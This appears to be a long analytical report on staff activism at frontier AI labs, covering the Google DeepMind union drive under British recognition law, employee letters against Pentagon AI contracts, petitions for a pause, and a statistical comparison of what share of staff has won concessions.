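Between staying and leaving, employees can threaten to leave unless management agrees to a particular demand. Alexander's contacts recommend getting legal advice first, and point people to Psst, a nonprofit that connects worried technology workers with lawyers. Employees used the same leverage in the OpenAI letter of 2023, but they had a more comfortable alternative. A researcher who demands a pause can expect job offers, but mostly from companies that have not paused either, so carrying out the threat may mean leaving the field or going back on the principle behind it. Managers will notice this and take the threat less seriously. Researchers can make the threat more believable by naming a destination they could accept, such as a university or an evaluation group, and by having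 enough money to accept lower pay.

Reports from late November suggest that supporters and opponents of a pause both still have people to persuade. More than two dozen people told Axios about divisions inside AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Some researchers wanted to stop training more powerful models, and several doubted that management took safety seriously. Executives were also divided, so a researcher who wants a pause may have allies among executives as well as colleagues, and will have less chance to help them win the argument after resigning.

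## Organising as a union: the dispute over military work at Google DeepMind

Sofia Liguori spent a year organising inside Google DeepMind before she resigned. Her former colleagues are still trying to become the first staff of a frontier AI company to win union recognition, which would require their employer to bargain with a union on behalf of a defined group of them. They turned to unions after several letters failed to keep Google out of military work.

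### What a union adds to a petition

Employees who petition against one contract have to collect signatures again to oppose the next, whereas a union continues between disputes. A union also has officials whom the company cannot fire, money for lawyers and a list of members that management doesn't see.

In Britain a union can also gain a legal right to negotiate, whereas Google has no duty to answer a letter, even one with 10,000 names on it. If the union proves enough support among a defined group of workers, the Central Arbitration Committee can declare it recognised, and the employer must then negotiate. The law sets the required level of support, so this is an unusual case in which a fixed share of staff can oblige a company to act, though only to negotiate.

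### Letters and recruiting, 2024 and 2025

Liguori first heard of Project Nimbus when Google fired American colleagues in April 2024 for protesting against it. She said in HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* that London had no movement to join at the time. She bought a Palestine hoodie and wore it to the office because she didn't know what else to do.

In May 2024 about 200 DeepMind employees, roughly 5% of the lab, signed an internal letter asking its leaders to cut off military users and set up a body to keep them out. Management replied at a staff meeting that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance. Eight months later Google deleted its public pledge against both.

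Union organisers took up the deletion as their cause. By April 2025 around 300 of DeepMind's London staff had sought to join the Communication Workers Union (CWU). Liguori learned that others were willing to act only when a colleague who was leaving for ethical reasons privately introduced her to the organisers.

The CWU and a larger union, Unite, were meanwhile recruiting across Google's UK business over more ordinary complaints. Unite's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched* lists the mass layoffs of 2023, repeated reorganisations, pay and the performance review system. Staff could back the campaign by signing Unite's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK*, and Unite promised that Google would get no details of who had signed. The two unions took Google UK to arbitration, and the Central Arbitration Committee published its *CAC Outcome* (2025) that November.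 The following May, a DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that neither DeepMind nor Google UK had a recognised union.

### The February letters and the Pentagon agreements

In February 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop its bans on military use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused. More than 100 Google employees who worked on AI then wrote to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, asking him to stop any deal that would allow either use. Dean had just publicly criticised mass surveillance.

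Staff at Google and OpenAI also published a joint letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". They argued that the Pentagon was trying to make each company afraid that the other would give in, and that this could work only while employees didn't know where their counterparts stood. In Chwe's terms, they were trying to create common knowledge across two rival workforces. The letter had more than 360 signatures on 27 February, over 300 of them from Google. Within days it had close to 900, about 800 from Google and 100 from OpenAI. Google's parent company employs roughly 190,000 people, so the Google signatories were about 0.4% of its workforce.

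On the evening of 27 February, the day of the first count and hours after the government acted against Anthropic, Sam Altman announced an agreement to put OpenAI's models on the Pentagon's classified networks for all lawful purposes. OpenAI said it had kept the two limits Anthropic wanted and added a third, against high-stakes automated decisions. It also said it would run the models only in the cloud and have its own security-cleared engineers involved. Critics replied that much of the contract's wording merely restated existing law and Pentagon policy, which the government could change.

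Three days later Altman announced new wording, under which the Pentagon would not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, and intelligence agencies would need a separate agreement. He admitted that the company had rushed. The new wording was a real concession on one of the signers' two concerns, though the contract still went ahead. OpenAI's customers were also angry, and some were switching to Anthropic's Claude, so the hundred signatures were only part of the reason for the change.

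Google signed a similar agreement in April, for "any lawful purpose", and more than 600 employees signed a letter against it, according to Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise*. Google says that the agreement contains limits and that its systems should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or for choosing targets autonomously without proper human control, according to Glavcom's *Працівники Google заявили про заборону говорити про ризики ШІ*, a Ukrainian report that drew on the BBC.

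On paper, Google adopted something close to what the letter to Dean had asked for, but nobody outside can check it, which is a problem for the signers. Andreas Kirsch doubted that Google could control how the military used its models in secret systems. Google's staff had a comparable problem in 2018 with the company's AI principles, although they could read those.

Google had more to lose by refusing in 2026 than it had over Project Maven. The Pentagon had ordered the military and all its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products, so executives could see what they might lose by refusing. Signing had also become less embarrassing, because OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted comparable terms. In the inequality from the invented lab, C had gone up and R had probably gone down. The protest was also much smaller than in 2018.

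### The union drive of 2026

Liguori helped to organise a demonstration outside DeepMind's London office in February, with banners that read "No AI in the kill chain" and "No Gemini for Genocide". The day after Google announced the Pentagon contract, she stopped working in protest by taking sick leave and holiday, which she called a personal sick-out.

In early May, members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at DeepMind voted by 98% to seek recognition. Only union members voted, though many readers took it for a vote of all DeepMind staff. Fortune reported that there had been no vote among employees generally, and Google told the magazine that "there has been no vote to unionize". The CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) gives the percentage but not the number of people who voted. If the electorate was the 300 people who sought to join a year earlier, and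 all of them voted, 98% would be 294 votes, which is 29% of a bargaining unit of 1,000 and about 25% of a unit of 1,200. The true figure may well be higher, because the union says that unprecedented numbers joined in the months before the vote.

According to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*, the organisers wanted Google to end the use of its AI by Israel and the US military, restore the deleted pledge, set up an independent ethics body, and give individuals the right to refuse projects on moral grounds. One employee told Fortune that a union might help the leadership "grow a spine".

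The unions' letter of 5 May gave Google ten working days to reply, and the company replied on the last of them, 19 May. A spokeswoman told LBC (*Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise*) that Google had declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but would meet them through Acas, the state-backed conciliation service, which she called "a standard next step". According to Reuters, this gave the two sides 20 working days for talks, which they could agree to extend. Without an extension, the period would have ended on 17 June.

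The unions did not apply to the Central Arbitration Committee until 12 November, probably because the talks ran on by agreement and the organisers used the summer to recruit. The organisers say management at first told staff that unions weren't democratic, but that this didn't persuade them. By December the organisers were describing managers to Steinhorn as "timid", which they attributed to the bad publicity after Liguori published the lifelong ban on criticism in her contract.

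Google's access agreement with a third union, Prospect, does not cover DeepMind, where a separate arrangement is expected, according to UA.News' *Google to grant union access to 7,000 employees*, which summarises a Guardian report. Google said it had signed the agreement to comply with the new law on access. An access agreement lets a union ask people to join but does not give it bargaining rights.

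### The British route to recognition

A union that wants recognition against the employer's wishes goes through these stages:

1. It writes to the employer and names the group it wants to represent, the "bargaining unit". The employer has ten working days to accept, refuse or offer talks.
2. If that fails, it applies to the Committee and shows that at least 10% of the unit are members.
3. The two sides agree on the unit, or the Committee decides it. If the unit changes, the Committee checks again that the application is valid.
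4. If more than half of the unit are members, the Committee can declare the union recognised without a ballot, though it may still order one, for example in the interest of good industrial relations.
5. Otherwise the workers vote in a secret ballot, and the union needs a majority of the votes cast.
6. The employer and the recognised union agree on how they will bargain. If they can't, the Committee imposes a procedure that a court can enforce.

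The Employment Rights Act 2025 made union recognition much easier. Unions used to have to show, when they applied, that a majority of the unit would probably favour recognition, which is why the Google UK campaign needed its petition. They also needed "yes" votes from at least 40% of everyone in the unit. The act removed both requirements and allows ministers to cut the membership test from 10% to as little as 2%.

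| | Unit of 1,000 | Unit of 1,200 |
|---|---|---|
| Members needed to apply, at 10% | 100 | 120 |
| Members needed if ministers chose 2% | 20 | 24 |
| Members needed to avoid a ballot | 501 | 601 |
| "Yes" votes needed if half the unit votes | 251 | 301 |
| "Yes" votes needed if 80% of the unit votes | 401 | 481 |
| Minimum "yes" votes under the old 40% rule | 400 | 480 |

The old rule made a difference only when fewer than 80% of the unit voted. If half of a 1,000-person unit voted, the union would have needed 400 of the 500 votes. It now needs 251, or 25.1% of the unit. The organisers told Steinhorn that they hoped more than half of 1,200 people would vote, with most in favour. The hypothetical 294 supporters from the May vote would win any ballot in which fewer than 588 people voted. If 600 people voted, they would be seven votes short of a majority.

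If the union lost, the law would bar it from applying again for substantially the same unit for three years. If the organisers are right about automation, some of the jobs might no longer exist by then.

### The size of the unit and the date of the ballot

Published figures for the size of the unit range from 1,000 to 1,200 people. They don't necessarily conflict, because the lower ones are rounded or are minimums, and the office may have grown. They probably all come from the union side. The legally relevant figure will be the one the Committee uses when it checks membership and draws up the list of voters, and that depends on who is in the unit. Who the extra 200 people are matters more to the result than their number. They would add only 50 to the number of votes needed if half the unit voted, but if they are managers or support staff whom the organisers never recruited, nearly all of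 them might vote "no".

Steinhorn wrote on 1 December that the vote would be "soon" but gave no date. Recent cases suggest a longer wait. The transport union RMT applied for recognition at Telent, a telecoms contractor, on 8 May 2026. Twelve weeks later, on 30 July, the Central Arbitration Committee was still deciding whether the application remained valid after the two sides had agreed on the bargaining unit (*Validity Decision*, 2026). At that pace, the DeepMind application would reach the same point at the beginning of February 2027.

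The CWU's attempt to organise an Apple shop in Cambridge took longer and failed. The union applied in May 2025, and in June 2026 the Central Arbitration Committee declared in its *Recognition Decision* (2026) that the union was not entitled to recognition. DeepMind's case could go faster if Google doesn't contest the bargaining unit. The Committee also appointed 23 new members in July to handle work arising from the Employment Rights Act 2025, according to its *CAC Expanded to Support Employment Rights Act Changes* (2026). Still, a ballot before the new year would need both sides to agree on nearly everything.

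### How American law differs

An American union needs signatures from 30% of the proposed unit before the National Labor Relations Board will hold an election. For a unit the size of DeepMind's, that is 300 to 360 people, three times the British figure. The union then needs a majority of the votes cast, as in Britain.

American law requires employers to bargain with a recognised union over a wider range of subjects. These are wages, hours and "other terms and conditions of employment", whereas the British list covers only pay, hours and holidays. Rules on disciplining an engineer who turns down a project are plausibly a condition of employment. The company's choice of customers probably isn't, because in 1981 the Supreme Court held that an employer need not bargain over a decision to close part of its business for purely economic reasons. DeepMind's organisers can therefore win recognition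 more easily under British law than they could in America, but they would find it harder to use for what they want.

### Pay, hours, holidays and the right to refuse

Google has insisted from the start on the British list of bargaining subjects. In May it said it was declining to bargain "on pay, hours and holiday", Alliance News reported, and LBC understood that business strategy and corporate governance were out of scope. Steinhorn reports that this limit on scope is now management's main legal argument. The organisers want the collective agreement to let staff withdraw from work on, for instance, technology that could help a government kill civilians indiscriminately or carry out surveillance.

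Google is right that winning a ballot would not give a union the legal power to make the company discuss Project Nimbus. But the law lets employers bargain over subjects beyond the legal minimum, and companies regularly sign agreements that cover far more than that. The bargaining agenda will depend on how much Google wants to keep these employees.

In Britain, a union can lawfully call a strike only over a trade dispute, which must relate mainly to matters such as terms of employment, discipline or the allocation of work. In 1977 BBC technicians threatened to block the broadcast of the FA Cup final to South Africa in protest against apartheid. The Court of Appeal ruled that this was not a trade dispute. But Lord Denning, one of the judges, suggested that it could have become one if the union had first asked for a contract term excusing its members from such broadcasts and the BBC had refused.

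The DeepMind organisers' demand for a right of refusal has almost exactly this form, but it would be unwise to rely on that. In a 1982 shipping case, a senior judge said that a union cannot turn a dispute with no real connection to employment into an employment dispute just by demanding that the employer write the issue into contracts. The demand would look most genuine if it came from people assigned to military projects.

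A right of refusal would also cover less of the work than its supporters would like. An engineer could decline to adapt a model for an air force, but the Pentagon uses Gemini, so everyone who improves Gemini improves it for the Pentagon too. One employee told Computer Weekly that even administrative uses made killing "cheaper, faster and more efficient". Acting on that view would mean refusing to work on the main product, and no company would put that right in a contract. The right would be valuable mainly for specialised projects, where a few refusals from the right people could leave nobody able to do the job. Managers would also learn how many people object more reliably from refusals than from any petition, because signing is easier than turning down an assignment.

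### Research strikes

DeepMind staff in several countries have considered a research strike, in which employees keep coming to work but abstain from anything they expect to significantly improve core products such as Gemini. They could still fix faults, write papers or run safety tests.

Researchers would find this easier to join than a walkout, and it would not harm customers. It would also target the company's greatest vulnerability, since falling a few months behind rivals may hurt a frontier lab more than an outage. Liguori told Steinhorn more bluntly that the makers of systems such as Gemini "cannot afford strikes", but added that she wasn't saying a strike was close.

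A research strike may go unnoticed, because research is unpredictable and a manager may not be able to tell the strike from a bad month. If so, it puts no pressure on anyone until the participants announce it, which exposes them. In Britain, a union can call industrial action without being recognised, provided that it ballots the members involved and the dispute qualifies. The law then protects participants from dismissal for taking part, though the employer may refuse to pay people who do only some of their work. In a research strike across DeepMind's offices, American employees would be in more danger, because the labour board and the courts do not protect workers who stay on the job and choose which tasks to do. It might be more sensible for the Americans to stop work altogether.

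### Colleagues who might vote no

Staff who oppose the union have had little part in the public argument. Steinhorn interviewed two anonymous supporters and Liguori, and Computer Weekly quoted a union official and an employee who backs the drive. The opponents' silence doesn't show that they are few. People who are content with their employer have little reason to contact a reporter, and in a London office where the union is popular, they may keep quiet for the same reasons dissenters do elsewhere.

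Some opponents of the union will agree with Google that the benefits of its government work outweigh the risks, or think that elected governments should have the best AI available. Leading researchers who negotiate their own pay may expect to do worse under a collective agreement. Others may want a union for pay and redundancy and resent one whose first demands concern Gaza and the Pentagon. Opponents can also object that, under the new rules, a quarter of the bargaining unit could choose a representative for everyone in it, including people who never joined the union.

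The last complaint is arithmetically correct, but anyone who dislikes the prospect can vote, and other elections don't count abstentions as votes against either. The complaint about priorities is harder to answer. The law would require Google to discuss only pay, hours and holidays with the union, but the organisers have campaigned mostly on other issues. A colleague who votes "yes" to stop military work may get a union that can't insist on discussing it, and one who wants help with pay may find that union officials spend their time on foreign policy. The organisers could reduce both risks by publishing, before the ballot, what they would ask for first.

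## What share of staff has been enough

British law sets how many votes DeepMind's organisers need, but no rule sets how many staff must sign a letter or threaten to quit for a campaign to succeed. Estimating that number means comparing the share of staff who took part in past campaigns, and two people can calculate shares for the same campaign that differ several hundredfold.

### What to divide by what

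In the DeepMind union drive, the voters were members of one union, 98% of whom voted yes, so Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026) does not show that a majority of the UK office voted for it. FutureSearch, a forecasting site, puts the drive's London supporters at roughly 300. That is 30% of the about 1,000 people whom, according to Fortune, the unions would represent. It is about 7% of DeepMind's 4,013 staff worldwide, an outside estimate for March 2026 from Revelio Labs' *How many employees work at DeepMind?*, and 0.15% of the nearly 199,000 people who work for Google's parent company, Alphabet.

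The numerator should count only current employees. The Hill described the right-to-warn letter as coming from 13 current and former employees, but only five of them still worked at an AI company. Former employees can embarrass an employer, but they can no longer withhold their labour. Anonymous signers should count if somebody has checked where they work. Leaving them out of *Pacing the Frontier* would reduce its launch total from 1,134 to 867. Executives are also employees, and too few to change the share much, but they should be excluded when the question is how hard staff pressed management, because they are part of management. Some signers may fit none of these groups. *Pacing the Frontier* was also signed by a consultant to Anthropic and a manager at the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI.

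The denominator is harder to choose. The most defensible choice is the workforce of the organization that can grant the demand, since that organization would suffer if the participants left. But people also use the AI division, the research staff or the team on the disputed project, and each gives a different share.

The share of staff who protested against Project Maven ranges from well under 1% to 17%, depending on who is counted. By early June 2018, 4,600 people had signed the petition. Newspapers that year gave Alphabet 70,000 employees, but that figure was probably out of date, since its annual reports counted 72,053 at the end of 2016 and 80,110 a year later. The signers were therefore between 5.7% and 6.6% of staff. About 27,000 of the 2016 employees worked in research and development, so the share would be 17% if every signer came from there, but nobody has checked whether they did.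 The project team had around 50 people, and how many of them signed is unknown. If only the 13 or so people who resigned count, the share is 0.02%.

Headcounts also go out of date quickly at companies growing this fast. OpenAI had 770 employees in late 2023, up from 375 that February, according to Pasricha, in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*. At least about half of the people who threatened to resign that November had joined since February. By March 2026 the company had 4,500 staff and planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year, according to Republic World's *OpenAI to Nearly Double Workforce To 8,000 By End-2026* (2026), which carried Reuters' summary of a Financial Times report. The 747 signers in 2023 were 97% of OpenAI's staff, but the same number would have been 17% in March 2026. Many of the new jobs are in sales and product development, so a group of core researchers can keep its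 leverage while its share of staff shrinks.

### Pacing the Frontier, company by company

Anthropic had 533 signers when the petition appeared on 28 July 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, which summarised the company's stock-market filing, Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026. If it grew steadily between those dates, it would have had between 4,500 and 4,900 employees in July, depending on whether it added the same percentage or the same number of people each month. That would mean 11% or 12% of its staff signed.

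OpenAI had 330 signers. If it was hiring at an even pace towards its year-end target, it had about 6,100 employees by then, so about 5% of its staff signed. The share would be 7% using the March headcount and 4% using the year-end target, so the true share is unlikely to be far outside that range.

Google's 191 signers were 0.1% of Alphabet's staff. If all of them had worked at DeepMind, they would have been 4.8% of its staff, but the actual share was lower because the list includes at least one person from Google Cloud and many who gave no department. Meta's 62 signers were a tiny share of its staff, 0.1% if the company had 60,000 employees.

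When the total had reached 1,386, Jasmine Wang, one of the three researchers OpenAI later fired, wrote in a post that TheZvi reproduced that she was "guesstimating" that 8–10% of all frontier-lab employees had signed. That implies a total workforce of 14,000 to 17,000. Anthropic and DeepMind together had about 9,300 people by late September, and OpenAI, on the same assumption of even hiring, had about 6,900. The 1,386 is 8.6% of their combined 16,200.

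So her guess holds up if "frontier lab" means those three organisations. The share would fall somewhat if the total included Meta's AI division, whose signers are already counted, and to about 0.7% if it included the rest of Alphabet. Tyler Johnston, who runs an AI watchdog group, told Nolan that there was "such strong consensus" across rival companies. Employees of rival companies did sign the same petition, but at least nine in ten employees at those companies had not, and nobody knows how many of those had read it and disagreed.

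### The campaigns side by side

The campaigns below run from the smallest share to the largest. Where the headcount is uncertain, the share is a range.

| Campaign | Who acted | Out of | Share | Kind of act | Addressed to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon leaves Anthropic, 2026 | 1 | 5,300 | 0.02% | Public resignation | AI companies | Partly |
| Project Nimbus, 2024 | About 50 | 180,000 (Alphabet) | 0.03% | Sit-in | Google | Lost |
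| Google's Pentagon deal, April 2026 | Over 600 | 199,000 (Alphabet) | 0.3% | Letter | Google | Lost |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", Google signers, 2026 | About 800 | 199,000 (Alphabet) | 0.4% | Open letter | Google | Lost |
| Right to warn, OpenAI signers, 2024 | 4 | 770 or more | 0.5% at most | Open letter, unnamed | AI companies | Partly |
| SB 1047, DeepMind signers, 2024 | 19 | 1,900–4,000 | 0.5–1% | Open letter | California's governor | Vetoed |
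| DeepMind's lifelong gag clause, 2026 | Dozens | 4,000 | About 1% | Internal protest after two leavers spoke out | Google | Won |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", OpenAI signers, 2026 | About 100 | 4,500 | 2% | Open letter | OpenAI | Partly |
| Pacing the Frontier, OpenAI signers, 2026 | 330 | 4,500–8,000 | 4–7% | Petition | US government | Company agreed |
| DeepMind and the military, 2024 | About 200 | 1,900–4,000 | 5–10% | Internal letter | DeepMind's leaders | Lost |
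| Project Maven, 2018 | 4,000–4,600 | 70,000–80,000 (Alphabet) | 5–7% | Internal letter | Google | Won |
| Pacing the Frontier, Anthropic signers, 2026 | 533 | 4,500–4,900 | 11–12% | Petition | US government | Company agreed |
| Google walkout, 2018 | 20,000, including contractors | 99,000 | 20% at most | One-day walkout | Google | Partly |
| DeepMind union, 2026 | About 300 | 1,000–1,200 | 25–30% | Union drive | Google | Undecided |
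| Altman's dismissal, 2023 | 747 | 770 | 97% | Threat to resign | OpenAI's board | Won |

"Won" means the employer did most of what the participants asked, even if it acted slowly and reversed part of it years later, as with Maven. "Partly" means the employer did some of what they asked or only promised to, and "lost" means it carried on as before. Other people would grade some of these cases differently.

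Google says its Pentagon agreement limits surveillance and autonomous targeting, and Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* reported that the February letter was about those uses, so a generous grader would move that row to "partly". Jacob Coxon's resignation would count as a loss under harsh grading. Anthropic's filing appeared seven weeks after he left, and Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads it as committing the company to outside evaluators but to slowing down only if the whole industry does.

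The 20% figure for the walkout counts contractors among the participants but not in the total workforce. In 2019 The New York Times reported that Google had 121,000 temporary and contract workers and 102,000 employees. Including contractors in the total would lower the share to about 9%.

The Dragonfly letter is missing because its result is hard to classify. The New York Times reported in August 2018 that about 1,400 Google employees, roughly 2% of Alphabet, had signed it. They mainly asked for more openness about projects like Dragonfly, but Google told a Senate hearing in July 2019 that it had ended the project. Counting the letter as a win would slightly improve the record of campaigns aimed at employers, from three outright wins in 11 to four in 12.

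This section omits the revolt over OpenAI's exit papers and OpenAI researchers' criticism of Greg Brockman's planned donation, because nobody seems to have published how many people took part. OpenAI gave way in both cases, so leaving them out probably makes small protests look less effective than they have been.

### The case for a single threshold

Someone who asks what percentage it takes is relying on an argument with three premises.

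1. Companies respond to how many of their staff act.
2. The response jumps at some share. Below it management refuses, and above it management gives way.
3. The jump comes at about the same share in every company.

The share of staff who sign a protest could plausibly matter because the number of signatures is one of the few things about it that executives can see. Many demands have a yes or no answer, so a gradual rise in pressure could produce a sudden change of mind. Frontier companies might also give way at similar points, since they make similar products and hire from the same small pool of people, who often move between them.

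A larger share of staff seems to help. Of the eleven campaigns that targeted an employer and have ended, the five with the smallest shares include three losses and no outright win, while the other six include three wins and one loss. This is weak evidence, because even if share made no difference, at least three of the four losses would fall among the five campaigns with the smallest shares about one time in five.

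The results line up better with what staff asked for. Six of the eleven campaigns demanded that the company give up military or government work, and all four losses were among those six. That would happen by chance about one time in 22. Both comparisons are weak, since anyone can find a grouping that fits once the results are in. But the one based on the demand also agrees with the arithmetic of the invented lab.

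There is less evidence for a jump. Seeing one would require following the same demand at the same company as the share of staff behind it rose, and OpenAI in November 2023 is the only case that comes close. The share there rose from 66% to 97% in less than a day, but the directors didn't settle until the next day, and the signatures were not the only pressure on them. Even if there was a jump, the evidence doesn't show at what share it happened.

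The four "partly" results also fit the idea poorly. Executives can change some wording, promise a review or meet half of a demand, so they don't have to switch suddenly from refusing to agreeing.

On a plain reading, the table contradicts the claim that every company has the same threshold. About 1% of DeepMind's staff were visibly protesting when Google gave way over the gag clause, but in 2024, 5–10% of the lab asked it to drop military users and got nothing.

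A defender of the fixed threshold could reply that Google gave up almost nothing by deleting a contract clause, so that case should not count. They could also argue that only Google could have ended the military work, so the 2024 letter's signers should be counted against Alphabet's whole staff, which makes the share 0.1%. Both points have some merit. If we accept them, every outright loss in the table was at 0.4% or below and every outright win was at 5% or above, so any threshold in between would fit.

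But if demands that are easy to grant are excluded, the threshold depends on what staff ask for, so it isn't fixed. The revised threshold also rests on two wins, Maven and the OpenAI revolt, which had almost nothing else in common. It has not passed a test at Google since 2018, though Google should be the easiest place to test it. A 5% threshold would require nearly 10,000 signatures at Alphabet today, and about 800 Alphabet employees signed the largest recent letter. Google might give way at 10,000 signatures, but it might also have given way at 800 if the contract had been as small as Maven's, or refused at 30,000 after seeing what the Pentagon did to Anthropic.

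The table doesn't contradict the weaker claim that a very large share of staff always gets something. Both employer campaigns above 10% that have ended got at least part of what they wanted. But two successes are weak evidence, because two out of two would happen about 5% of the time even if such campaigns succeeded only 22% of the time.

### Missing failures, late joiners and friendly executives

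Even a careful table like this is biased toward protests that became public, and more arithmetic can't fix that. Reporters hear about protests that grow or get people fired, but seldom about a letter that 40 people signed and a vice-president ignored. Andreas Kirsch's formal complaint about DeepMind's gag clause got nowhere, and outsiders know this only because he later published the clause. If staff at these companies had sent ten other letters that failed unnoticed, the rate of outright wins would fall from three in 11 to three in 21, or 14%.

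Wiblin calls the track record of people pressing AI companies, from inside and outside, "pretty remarkable" for the modest effort involved. He may be right, but he is judging from cases that made the news. Those can leave out failed attempts, but also successes, such as when a manager drops a plan after talking privately with two researchers.

A second problem is that people join when they think a campaign is winning, so the final count overstates the share that was enough to win. The last 240 or so signers at OpenAI in 2023 added their names to a letter that two-thirds of their colleagues had already signed. "We Will Not Be Divided" had just over 160 signers from Google and 40 from OpenAI on the evening of 26 February, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). When Altman announced his Pentagon agreement the following evening, the total was around 360,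 including over 300 from Google. OpenAI's signers were then about 1% of its staff at most. The 2% in the table includes people who signed afterwards, when the company was facing criticism and was about to amend the agreement's wording. For Maven, the right figure is the count when Diane Greene and her colleagues decided, probably between the 4,000 of mid-May and the 4,600 of early June.

The share of staff who sign is hardest to interpret when executives are already sympathetic, because their support can lead employees to sign. About 11% of Anthropic's staff signed Pacing the Frontier, by far the largest share among the four big companies. Anthropic was also the only one of the four whose chief executive had signed, and its own research had already called for something similar. The petition's site listed chief scientists and chief executives at the top, so employees wondering whether it was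 safe to sign saw the bosses' names first. Anthropic's position is at least as likely to have produced the 11% share as to have resulted from it, but someone who knew only the shares and the companies' responses would conclude that the signers had moved the company.

OpenAI, which by some accounts helped to shape the text, is a milder case. Meta is a useful check on this explanation. Its chief AI scientist and a vice-president of AI research both signed, but only 62 people there did in all. Staff may look more to the company's official position than to individual executives, and Meta took no position. It may also be that fewer people at Meta work on frontier AI or worry about it.

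This is why the two Pacing the Frontier rows stay out of the tally of wins and losses.

### Support that nobody has counted

The number of employees who openly take part is a lower bound on the number who sympathize, and what a company should expect next depends greatly on the size of the gap. An anonymous staff survey would be the obvious way to measure it, but no frontier company seems to have published one about any of these disputes, and no outside group seems to have reached enough of a company's staff to run one.

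The closest substitute for a survey of frontier staff is a late-2023 survey of a wider group, 2,778 published AI researchers, by the research organisation AI Impacts. Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on how the question was asked, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. If frontier staff held the same views, four to six of them would have that fear for every person who signed Pacing the Frontier.

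The comparison is loose because most respondents didn't work at frontier companies, people who expect catastrophe may avoid working there, and the survey predates the incidents of 2026, which alarmed many people. Fear also doesn't imply support for a particular demand. Someone can think extinction quite possible and still believe their own lab should go as fast as it can, which is how Coxon described many colleagues at Anthropic.

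The petition contains some evidence of hidden support. If 267 people withheld their names from a request that managers mostly welcomed, presumably more would do so for one that managers disliked. The number of signers at OpenAI grew from 330 at launch to 394 by October, a rise of about a fifth. Some of the extra 64 may have been waiting to see who else would sign, and others may not have heard of the petition before, but the totals don't show how many were in each group.

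A survey could help estimate how many employees would sign a petition if it named one demand and asked whether respondents support it, how many colleagues would have to sign before they did, and whether they would leave if management refused. Answers to the second question would give the distribution of thresholds in Granovetter's model, which an organiser could use to work out roughly where a petition would stall. Asking only whether people are worried about AI would reveal little. People are bad at predicting their own courage, though, and few would answer truthfully if they thought the company could trace their replies. An outside group would have to run the survey and confirm that respondents worked where they said.

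### An estimate for a new petition

The table can still supply a rough starting point for a forecast. Suppose that in early 2027, 500 people at a lab with 5,000 staff sign a letter under their own names, asking management to publish, by a fixed date, written rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations, much as the three fired OpenAI researchers did. Twenty-five of the signers are senior pretraining researchers, and nobody threatens to leave.

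Three of the 11 finished employer campaigns (27%) won outright. With so few cases, a standard 95% interval for the underlying rate runs from about 10% to 57%. Even that interval is too narrow, because the cases are not independent. Seven of the 11 took place at Google or DeepMind, and some of them involved the same people.

Odds make the adjustments easier to follow. Three wins to eight other results is odds of 0.375, and each consideration multiplies the odds.

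| Step | Multiplier | Odds | Chance of an outright win |
|---|---|---|---|
| All finished employer campaigns: 3 of 11 | | 0.375 | 27% |
| The demand is not about a government contract: 2 of 5 | 1.8 | 0.67 | 40% |
| The signers include people who are hard to replace | 1.5 | 1.0 | 50% |
| Nobody threatens to leave | 0.8 | 0.8 | 44% |
| Failed petitions go unreported | 0.5 | 0.4 | 29% |

Only the 1.8 comes from the table, and it is based on five cases, whose 95% interval runs from 12% to 77%. The other multipliers are judgements. The 1.5 for scarce researchers reflects how much a company stands to lose if they leave, and it should be nearer 1 if AI companies can easily hire from one another. The 0.5 is based on assuming about one unreported failure for every campaign known to have fallen short. Someone who accepts the method but chooses different numbers could reasonably get an estimate anywhere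 from 10% to 60%.

Staff would be more likely to get something if they made a demand other than an end to government work. All five campaigns that did so got at least part of what they asked for. But rules vague enough to please everyone would also count as a partial win, and they might not make staff any safer.

How credible a threat to leave is depends on details that differ between labs. IBTimes UK reported that Anthropic's outstanding stock options were worth about $98 billion more than their exercise cost at the end of June 2026, and that staff could already exercise about half of that. The filing doesn't disclose who holds what, but at most 18% of the September workforce had been there at the end of 2024, so probably only a small minority are rich enough to leave without hesitation, and most of their colleagues would forfeit a great deal. A threat from the same people would also be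 more believable in the spring of 2027 than in December 2026, because some employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day of trading in November, but a further 35% only after the company publishes its 2026 results. If the 25 pretraining researchers made such a threat, and had offers they could accept in good conscience, replacing the 0.8 multiplier with 1.5 would raise the estimate from 29% to 43%.

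Doubling the signers to 1,000 would also help, but the table doesn't show how much. If it multiplied the odds by 1.1, the chance would rise from 29% to 31%. If it doubled the odds, the chance would rise to 44%. The organiser might do better to persuade ten more people in pretraining.

Changing the demand would matter most. Suppose the same 500 people asked the lab to stop training more powerful models for six months, whatever its rivals did. Only one of the six campaigns against government work won outright, and applying the same three judgements to that rate gives an 11% chance of success. That is still too high, because a pause would cost the lab far more than losing any contract in the table. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors that its core plan is to have AI systems improve their successors, and that it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. No company in the table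 has stopped work of that importance because its staff asked. A few per cent is a fair guess at the petition's chance of success, and 1,000 signatures would not change it much.
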